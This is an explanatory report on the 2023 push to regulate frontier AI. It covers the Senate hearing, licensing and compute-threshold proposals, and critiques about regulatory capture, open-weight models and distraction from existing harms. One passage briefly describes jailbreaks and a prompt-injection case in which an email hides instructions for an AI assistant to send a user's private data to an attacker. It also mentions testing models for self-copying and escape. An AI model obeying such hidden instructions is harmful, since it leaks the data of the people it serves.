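# Regulatory capture and distraction critiques of the 2023 frontier AI regulation agenda

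## The 2023 proposals and the three objections to them

In 2023, AI companies, policy researchers and some legislators proposed special rules for the most capable AI models, which this report calls the 2023 frontier agenda. The proposals covered safety standards, duties to report to the government and, in some versions, a licence requirement for building or releasing a model. Supporters were worried about severe dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons. Critics objected that the rules would shield the leading companies from competition, that those companies had too much influence over writing them, and that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

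*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. In mid-2023 the term therefore referred mainly to the successors of GPT-4, then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It excluded narrow systems, such as a program that searches only for toxic molecules, however dangerous they were.

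### From the Senate hearing to Bletchley Park

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by outside experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license such a vast technology. Altman replied that the scheme was for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not the models available then.

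A licence is government permission that someone must obtain before doing something. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, from 2013 to 2017. He stressed in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a licence works by excluding those who don't have one. A radio station needs a licence to use its frequency, and Wheeler's agency shut down a pirate station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham instead compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman agreed.

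Such a scheme needs a rule about who must apply. When Senator Jon Ossoff raised this, Altman said the easiest rule would be a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of calculations used to train a model. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents, but thought it would be harder to define. He wanted a different, lighter framework for startups, individual researchers and the "open-source community" below either threshold.

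People in this debate mostly used "open-source AI" to mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input, and anyone who has them can use and modify the model without going through its maker. The usual example was LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Its weights leaked in early 2023, and Meta then built a strategy around releasing LLaMA models for free, with some restrictions on their use. Computer scientists often reserve "open-source" for software without such restrictions.

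Much of the later criticism was already raised at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as those that affect elections, through existing regulators, and she warned against failing to hold companies accountable for "the harms that they're causing today". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported an agency but named regulatory capture as an obvious danger. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Altman himself told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that it would be a mistake to impose a burden that OpenAI could bear but a smaller company could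 not.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no leader of Meta. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up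 discussion. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already causing, but the statement itself mentions none of that harm and proposes no law.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, set out detailed proposals for safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. On 21 July the Biden administration announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, protect unreleased model weights from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and prioritize research on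 bias and privacy.

Licensing was proposed again on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), when Hawley and the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, announced a framework for legislation. Their proposal was broader than Altman's. In the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The framework would also let victims sue and set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns", the revolving door being the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it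 regulates.

President Biden took a milder course in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October. Companies training the largest models had to inform the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, but they did not have to ask permission. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied this duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, until officials set a better threshold. This became the best-known compute threshold. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination,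 consumer protection and workers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which assigns developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, including Amazon Web Services and xAI, as participants in a session with government leaders. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models. Neither the summit nor the executive order created a licensing requirement, and at the end of 2023 a company in the United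 States or Britain could still train a frontier model without a licence.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Accusations of regulatory capture were common in 2023, but many of the accusers never defined the term. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws a two-part test from the social science literature. The policy outcome must be against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have caused it. By this test, a bad law that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is a good law that they asked for.

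The best-known theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971. In what scholars now call classical capture, established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out, such as a licensing requirement that a large company can meet but a new one cannot. Later writers added the opposite case, corrosive capture, in which firms obtain weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all. In Wheeler's account of US broadcasting, which has elements of both, licences protected their holders from competition, and over the years the industry got rid of many of the public duties that originally came with them.

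Influence alone does not prove capture of either kind. Regulators often know less about a technology than the firms that build it, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both unavoidable and desirable, particularly in AI. Altman proposed a licence, and OpenAI employees helped write a paper in favour of regulation, but these facts support only the second half of the test, and only partly, because a proposal may change nothing. The first half is harder to establish because people disagree about what the public interest requires; the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. People will see a strict licence as protection or merely as a burden depending on how likely they think catastrophic misuse is.

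### The three objections

The first objection is classical capture. Open-source developers, technology investors and free-market think tanks argued that a licence would favour established companies because newcomers and volunteer projects could not afford to comply. Clément Delangue, head of the open-model host Hugging Face, wrote that a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, published the week after the hearing, linked Altman's proposal to a leaked memo in which a Google engineer conceded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source rivals.

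Civil society groups and academic critics of the technology industry objected to how the proposals were developed. Company staff testified, co-wrote the research and met officials in private, so they could shape which problems and remedies legislators considered before anyone drafted a bill. At the May hearing, Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send Kennedy the names of qualified people.

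The third objection came mainly from AI ethics researchers and, again, civil society groups. They held that warnings about extinction took time and political energy away from harms already attributed to deployed systems, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuses. On this view, the warnings also suited the companies, which could discuss the dangers of future products and say less about the faults of current ones.

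People often grouped these objections together, but they can lead to opposite demands. An investor who fears classical capture wants fewer rules, or none for open models. A civil rights group that fears corrosive capture, or thinks the rules have the wrong target, wants more rules for ordinary systems that decide about jobs, loans or housing. A high compute threshold exempts small developers, which answers much of the objection about classical capture, but it also exempts most of the AI that people encounter in daily life. If AI companies lobbied against strict rules in the following years, that would count against the idea that they wanted a licence as a barrier to rivals, but it would support the suspicion that they wanted weak regulation.

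The accusers also had an interest in the outcome. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate talk of capture, and their examples include Delangue, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the May hearing itself, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Neither Altman's arguments nor his opponents' are wrong just because the people making them had an interest in the outcome.

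A critic can still hold several of the objections without contradiction. Wheeler thought that licensing would enrich incumbents and reach too few systems, and he proposed standards of behaviour for every AI provider, under a new agency but without licences. Marcus likewise warned the senators that regulation might resemble "greenwashing", changing little about what the large companies do, and still cost enough to keep small ones out.

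## The proponents' case and the dangers they conceded

Many existing and proposed AI laws in 2023 dealt with particular uses, such as policing, and Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the senators for more rules of that kind. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but not enough for frontier AI models. A regulator can supervise the power companies that use a model, but not the criminals and hostile governments that might obtain it. They therefore wanted oversight to begin during development. Their three reasons were that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a deployed model safe, and models spread quickly.

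### Why regulate models as well as their uses

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. As developers add computing power and data, its average error falls smoothly. Particular skills are harder to forecast. Anderljung and colleagues cite models that, as they grew, suddenly improved at unscrambling words, modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and answering questions in Farsi. Developers cannot test for every skill, and some gains come after release without any change to the model itself. Users got better answers by asking a model to reason step by step, or by giving it a calculator or a search engine. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and become dangerous later.

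Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors had argued a few months earlier that these sudden jumps were a mirage produced by the scoring. If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, a model that improves steadily will score almost nothing and then seem to leap ahead. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would predict them. That is a good answer for a regulator, who has to act on what people can forecast now. But it supports only the claim that capabilities are hard to predict, not that dangerous ones are coming. If researchers found a measure that gave reliable early warning, there would be less reason to oversee large models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

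Deployed models were already proving hard to make safe in 2023. Companies trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but users soon found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that got around the refusals. Attackers could also hide instructions in text that a model would read. For example, an email that looked harmless to its recipient could contain instructions for an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to the attacker. Developers cannot simply remove every harmful skill, because the same skill often has good uses. A model that writes persuasive copy is useful to both a business and a propagandist.

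If harm depends on context that the developer can't see, then rules about uses are the natural remedy, which also supports Montgomery's side of the argument. Anderljung and colleagues answer that some capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, could cause so much damage that punishing the user afterwards would be no remedy. They limit their case for regulating development to models that might have such capabilities.

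Models also spread. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023, but running a finished model cost far less, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of the model's announcement. Researchers outside DeepMind needed about two years to release an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, the company's system for predicting protein structures. A Stanford team spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, but the result fell short of it. Anderljung and colleagues cautioned that these examples were not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. They called open release an important public good and wanted developers to hold back only potentially dangerous models, until they could deploy them safely.

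The proponents' argument depends on frontier models being expensive to create but cheap to copy. If models became cheap to create as well, a government could no longer find and supervise the few companies able to make them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could build such a model, governments might have to put more effort into regulating its use and defending against misuse.

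### Standards, information and enforcement

Their proposed regime had three parts. One was a process in which AI ethics and safety experts, other researchers and consumer representatives would help write safety standards, which governments could later make compulsory. As a starting point, the authors suggested that developers test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend. Outside experts would also examine the model, and the results would determine whether and how the company could release it. For example, a company could freely release a chatbot that answered elementary-school biology questions, but it should not release, and should consider deleting, an assistant able to design a pathogen as harmful as COVID and order its manufacture. Companies would repeat a lighter version of the assessment after release, perhaps every three months, in case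 users had found new ways to extend a model's abilities.

Regulators would also need to know what companies were building. Governments could obtain this information through compulsory disclosure, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining part was enforcement, for which the mildest option was voluntary certification. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that it would be enough. A government could instead empower an authority to publicise violations, impose fines and, in serious cases, bar a company from the market, or it could require a licence. The authors thought governments could already promote standards and consider collecting more information, but they set stricter conditions for licensing.

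### The licence and its models in other industries

Licensing allows the government to stop a dangerous release beforehand, rather than fine a company after it has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless considered licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", and only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to the risk.

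They envisaged one licence for deploying a model widely and potentially another for developing it. A deployment licence alone might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before release, and companies often use new models internally or let contractors test them first. Some models might never go on general sale. To obtain a development licence, a company might have to protect its model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before it began training. They did not want these duties to overburden newcomers, and suggested that governments could limit the costs for smaller organisations through subsidies and other support.

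They pointed to aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking to show that such permission is common in dangerous industries. Drug approval is the closest parallel to a deployment licence, because a manufacturer must test a drug properly before selling it. Marcus recommended the same approach to the U.S. Senate. A developer would have to explain why a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would review the explanation. But a manufacturer tests a drug as a treatment for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and its customers can extend its abilities after approval. Anderljung and colleagues also admitted that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities yet existed, so a regulator who copied drug approval in 2023 would have had little basis for a decision.

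A bank needs its licence for as long as it operates, and European supervisors can withdraw it. A similar licence could work for a company that runs a model on its own servers, since the regulator could order it to stop. It would do little about an open-weight model, because withdrawing the developer's licence would not delete the copies that other people had downloaded. Senator Graham's comparison with nuclear power plants has the same flaw, since a reactor, unlike a downloaded model, stays where its owner built it.

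The authors compared a development licence to the rules for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens. The United States requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft and restricts how people may fly them, because a test flight can kill someone before the aircraft goes on sale. Training a model is not dangerous in the same obvious way, so the comparison holds only if the model could do damage, or reach people who would misuse it, before its release.

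The rules on pathogens match that worry better. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Model weights resemble a pathogen in that a small leak can lead to many copies. But officials list a pathogen because they know it is dangerous, whereas a licence for frontier AI would also cover models whose dangers nobody had yet established.

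The fact that another industry requires licences does not show that licensing works well there. Senator Blumenthal thought that government regulation had produced five failures for every success, and his examples included the drug regulator. He warned that if Congress created an AI agency without enough money and scientific expertise, companies would "run circles around" it.

### What the authors conceded

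Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism that followed. They wrote that a licensing regime could centralise power in the companies that held the licences. They saw a continuing risk that rules would be biased towards industry, because private companies often have the most advanced knowledge and their expertise would inform the rules. They noted that regulators who know much less than the companies are easier to capture, and that even expert regulators can end up strengthening incumbents. They also worried that governments might abuse their power over who could build a model, that regulation might slow useful innovation, and that companies might move to countries with weaker rules.

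To limit the concentration of power, the proponents said governments should be able to stop companies from abusing a dominant position, and should support wide access to low-risk AI. They wanted regulators to avoid capture by consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts and reassessing the rules regularly. Officials would rotate between roles and would have to observe a "cooling off" period before working for a company they had regulated. The proponents also urged governments to seek detailed advice from academics and civil society before carrying out any of the proposals.

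Few of these remedies were specific enough to put into a bill. Cooling-off periods and job rotation come closest, but they appear in a footnote, and the authors suggested no length for either. They didn't estimate what a licence would cost a small developer, so it is impossible to tell how large the subsidy would have to be. They also didn't say which agency should enforce the rules. A long cooling-off period could make it even harder for a regulator to hire people who understand frontier models, because many of them work for the companies that build the models and would be less willing to take the job.

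The authors presented the paper as a set of initial proposals, so some vagueness is understandable. Premature rules might become rigid and outdated, but AI was advancing quickly and an effective regime would take a long time to build. They concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not prevent immediate action. Starting with standards and information, and leaving licences until the evidence justified them, is a sensible response to this dilemma. But they did not settle how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and much of it would come from the developers' own tests.

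### Smaller models and existing harms

The most concrete protection the proponents offered small developers was a possible exemption from frontier rules for any model trained with less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the threshold that President Biden's executive order later used. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone, so a company above the threshold could probably afford to comply.

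They recognised that a fixed threshold would become less reliable, because better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, and because somebody could take an open-weight model from just below the threshold and train it further. They thought one possible solution was to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. At the same prices, those requirements would apply to training runs costing about $10 million or even $1 million. That would put some of the burden back on the open-weight developers the exemption was meant to spare.

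At the hearing Altman had asked for lighter treatment of startups and open-source projects, and on 22 May 2023 he and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the point more strongly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes an international inspection authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, for future systems far more capable than any at the time. It also argues that companies and open-source projects should be free from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" when their models fall below "a significant capability threshold". This exemption directly answers the accusation that Altman wanted to make his smaller rivals apply for permission to build ordinary models.

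The exemption would also have covered OpenAI's own products. Altman and his colleagues thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely responses were appropriate. Six days earlier, when Blumenthal asked about independent testing of models such as ChatGPT, Altman had called independent audits "very important". He had also told Welch that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model could cause great harm. The emphasis had clearly changed, although the statements are compatible if he meant different kinds of audit.

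The technology ethicist Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, took the exemption as evidence that Altman opposed regulation while asking governments to protect OpenAI's market position. The exemption's text cannot establish Altman's motive, but Bryson was right that the exemption would have spared the AI products then on sale from the new controls. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that two years later Altman and other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI.

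Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that governments should urgently address the risks posed by existing systems, and that frontier rules should complement this work. Their exemption applied only to the frontier rules, and they recommended several of their standards, including risk assessments and outside testing, for current models as well. But they proposed nothing specific against, for example, discriminatory hiring software, and they acknowledged that their plan would leave many harms unaddressed.

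### Principles before detailed rules

A year later, some of the same researchers returned to the question of how detailed regulation should be. A principle might require only that frontier AI be safe and secure, whereas a rule might prescribe a particular test. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that lawmakers start mainly with principles and add more detailed rules as knowledge improved. In the meantime, regulators and outside bodies would watch the companies closely, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise. These main recommendations did not include a licence.

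Schuett and colleagues also explained more fully why companies should not regulate themselves. Market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety, and an accident could injure people who never bought the product and cost more than the company could pay. They added that democratic governments should have a say in a technology likely to transform society. They accepted that frontier AI was already causing harm, for example through discriminatory outputs and fake pornography. They reported that recent assessments had found no meaningful increase in biological risk from the models of the time, although they expected later models to be more dangerous.

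Their advice rests on several assumptions, which they listed so that others could challenge them. They assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators know less than developers do. A broad principle then carries its own danger of capture, because an inexperienced regulator may accept whatever the companies are already doing. The plan therefore depends on close oversight and public expertise, which are harder for a government to provide than the principles are to adopt. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that frontier developers could cope with uncertainty about what the law required. That is plausible for Google or OpenAI, but a new company approaching the frontier might find a vague duty harder to meet than a precise one.

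## The objection that licensing would protect the leading companies

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences. Many critics thought that was reason enough to reject it. Some expected the rules to cost small companies too much. Others expected them to stop developers from releasing model weights at all, which is a separate complaint because such a ban could affect companies however rich they were.

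### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 George Stigler challenged the usual assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. He thought that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley quoted that sentence at a conference in September 2023 before discussing OpenAI, as Mollman reported in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (2023).

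Stigler reasoned that a government can help a company by paying subsidies, holding up prices or making it illegal for anyone new to enter the market. A handful of established companies each have a lot to gain from a ban on new competitors, so they will pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Millions of customers share the cost, and few of them will campaign over a slightly higher price or a product that never appeared. Airlines are a standard example. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, approved no new trunk carriers (large airlines on the main routes) in 40 years.

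A licence also costs the established company money, but the company can still benefit if the cost hurts its rivals more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it does not grow with sales. If tests, audits and lawyers cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it.

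But a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt a startup of that size. A company that can find about $100 million for a training run above the threshold can probably find another $10 million, and the price of computing would keep most newcomers out anyway. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses, so it would generally exempt small companies.

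These exemptions work best for a company that plans to stay small, because one that hopes to overtake OpenAI has to cross the threshold eventually, perhaps after spending most of its money and selling very little. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute shared Bryson's complaint that a high threshold left out everything OpenAI was already selling.

Companies can plan for a known cost more easily than for an official's judgement. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* gave several reasons to think that simply copying the approval system of the FDA, the US drug regulator, would suit frontier AI badly. For a new company, the main danger is delay. Officials have a reason to be slow, because one who approves a harmful model may face an inquiry, while hardly anyone will notice a good model that waited an extra year. An established company can keep selling its older models in the meantime, but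 a newcomer may have nothing else to sell, and investors will consider that before funding it.

Established companies also have an advantage when the regulator decides what to test. In 2023 few people outside them had worked on a frontier model, so officials would have had to borrow the companies' methods. The resulting tests could favour those companies even if everyone acted in good faith. Asked how they keep a model safe, OpenAI's engineers would probably describe filters and monitoring on OpenAI's own servers, and a rule based on that would suit companies that work the same way. A rival with a different design would have to imitate them or persuade the agency that its own method was as good.

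How much protection a licence gives depends partly on how many the government will issue. Wheeler's former agency oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in his essay for Brookings he concluded that federal licensing had created quasi-monopolies. But two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* quotes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, comparing an AI licence to a driving licence, which the state gives to anyone who passes the test, with no limit on the number issued. Altman's proposal was too brief to show which kind of licence it would have produced.

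Wheeler wanted standards for a product's effects instead. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a toy whose electronics gave off a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet the agency's limits on interference, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to build it. Such a standard gives officials less power to choose who may compete. But it would apply to every AI provider, including many small companies that Altman's licence would have spared, and they would have to pay for the tests.

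### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory does not explain how politicians can defend a protective rule in public. The economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote the Reason essay, offered an explanation in the 1980s that he called "bootleggers and Baptists." Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to cooperate or even approve of each other. Yandle thinks a regulation lasts especially well when it has both moral and commercial support.

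Yandle saw Altman as combining a moral appeal to the survival of humanity with a commercial interest, since his company could gain a head start by helping to set everyone else's standards. Yandle did not claim to know whether Altman was sincere. He worried more about endless consultation than about a single strict rule. He feared that companies trying out new products with officials in a regulatory "sandbox" would learn what their competitors were developing and begin to behave like a cartel.

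Three weeks after the Senate hearing, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had used the same model in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely feared a catastrophe, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI suppliers, protected from startups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but by 2023 the same banks were much larger.

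Andreessen's banking example is weaker than it looks. Some of the big banks' growth came from emergency takeovers during the crisis, before Congress passed the law, and the banks might have grown just as fast without it. To show capture, he would have to identify the provisions that the big banks obtained and explain how these held smaller banks back.

Andreessen also suspected people who are paid to study AI's dangers, whether at universities, think tanks or activist groups, of being bootleggers. That test would disqualify paid experts on almost any danger, and it would also count against investors in AI startups. Andreessen's own side fits the Baptists-and-bootleggers model quite well, because it includes programmers who believe in free software on principle and is funded by investors who want cheap models for their startups. His firm, a16z, later repeated the charge and gave it as the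 reason for building a political programme.

Bootleggers profited from the Sunday ban whether or not it did the public any good, so their support is no evidence either way. Andreessen accepted this, writing that the Baptists could be right and still serve as cover, and that impugning people's motives was not enough. He then argued that AI has no goals of its own and will not decide to kill anyone. If he is right, there is much less reason to fear a rogue AI, but his argument does not cover what a person with bad intentions might do with AI. Similarly, under the test for capture that Wei and colleagues use, a critic who has shown that a company would gain from a rule must still show that the public would lose.

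### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Other critics put less weight on motives and asked whether a licence would work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) began with enforcement, arguing that malicious developers would train models without permission. To catch them, a regulator would have to watch data centres for customers who used unusual amounts of computing, and the number of data centres to watch would grow as training became cheaper.

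Training costs were falling quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. It needed 384 Nvidia processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. That comes to about $800,000 at the lowest price they listed, $1.44 an hour, and nearly $2.3 million at the highest, $4.10, although large customers usually pay less than the hourly rate.

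Falcon was much cheaper than GPT-4, and Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that licensing only models above a compute threshold might be more feasible. They thought this would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer cooperated, and that it would gain a few years at most. A supporter of licensing could accept that estimate, because a few years would be valuable if governments used them to improve vaccine production or repair vulnerable software.

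Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that having fewer developers would create other dangers. Thousands of applications already relied on GPT-3.5, so someone who found a flaw in it could attack all of them. If many employers screened job applications with the same model, a candidate might be rejected by all of them. The few remaining developers would influence what opinions people could express through their products, and perhaps what people believed. They could also dismiss outside critics as ignorant of the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture.

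The claims that licensing would shut out rivals and that it could not be enforced are in some tension, because an unenforceable licence will not exclude many rivals. They can both be true if honest companies obey the law and dangerous people ignore it, in which case the public would suffer a more concentrated industry without getting the safety. This worry is serious for models that cost $1 million to train, but less serious at $100 million, since few groups could have secretly bought that much computing in 2023.

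Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher at the education and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) as a hostile review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that licensing would be dangerous in the case its proponents feared most, in which AI became the most powerful technology in history. If AI's progress reached a limit instead, he thought licensing would be unnecessary and might lead to some capture, but people could live with that.

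He reasoned that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that is impossible to misuse. The only way to prevent misuse of a model is therefore to keep it private and let the public use it only through a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The company's staff would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, which would increase their lead. Large companies and most governments could spend about $100 million on a model of their own, and criminals could steal one. Everyone else would depend on whatever service the owners chose to offer.

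Howard's argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so it is awkward for people who support licensing because they expect very powerful AI. He preferred to regulate how AI is used. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also secure equipment such as DNA printers. He trusted that most people with access to powerful models would use them to create and protect, and that they could deal with those who did not.

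That is plausible in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw can often send every user a fix within days. It is less plausible for a new pathogen, which could spread widely before anyone made a vaccine. Howard also compared licensing with a world more equal than the real one. By his own account, GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million to train, and OpenAI kept the weights secret although no law required it to. A licence would make the inequality worse only if it stopped somebody from building or releasing a rival model.

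### Why open-weight models are a separate problem

Open-weight developers had a particular reason to think licensing would stop them from releasing their models. Some licence conditions, such as a risk assessment or secure storage during training, apply before release, and an open-weight developer can meet them as well as anyone. Others continue after release, such as monitoring for misuse, cutting off dangerous customers or withdrawing the model. A developer that has published the weights can't meet these, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Howard pointed out that even if an open model had the same training as an approved closed one, its developer could never give the same guarantee. A licence with lasting conditions on use might therefore amount to a ban on open release.

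The effect of a ban on open release would depend little on company size. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, would be in the same position as a group of volunteers, and a subsidy would help neither. A licence could also permit open release but cost more than any startup can pay. Still, a ban would affect competition indirectly, because many startups adapt a free open-weight model instead of training their own or paying OpenAI. The ban would hurt these startups even though they might never apply for a licence themselves.

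Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the conflict. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the rule would be meant to stop its open release. The disagreement is mostly about which models are that dangerous and whether the developer or the government should bear the burden of proof.

Howard quoted researchers from Stanford and Princeton who thought that open models distributed power and made security flaws easier to find. Wheeler liked the idea of free models that lowered the cost of medical research, but found it frightening that people could adapt the same models for harm, and mentioned the recent surge in fake video and audio. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that open models needed guardrails, but had none to propose yet. A compute threshold avoids the problem only while the open models that people want to release stay below it.

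Lawsuits, which Hawley preferred to an agency, could also protect the leading companies. Willison (2024) quotes Howard's later warning that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create those tools. Howard's objection does not apply to a law that lets victims sue only the person who misused the tool, but that person may be hard to find or have no money.

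### Critics with money at stake

Some of the best-known defenders of open models in the autumn of 2023 were executives and investors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Around the same time, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Hassabis publicly disagreed.

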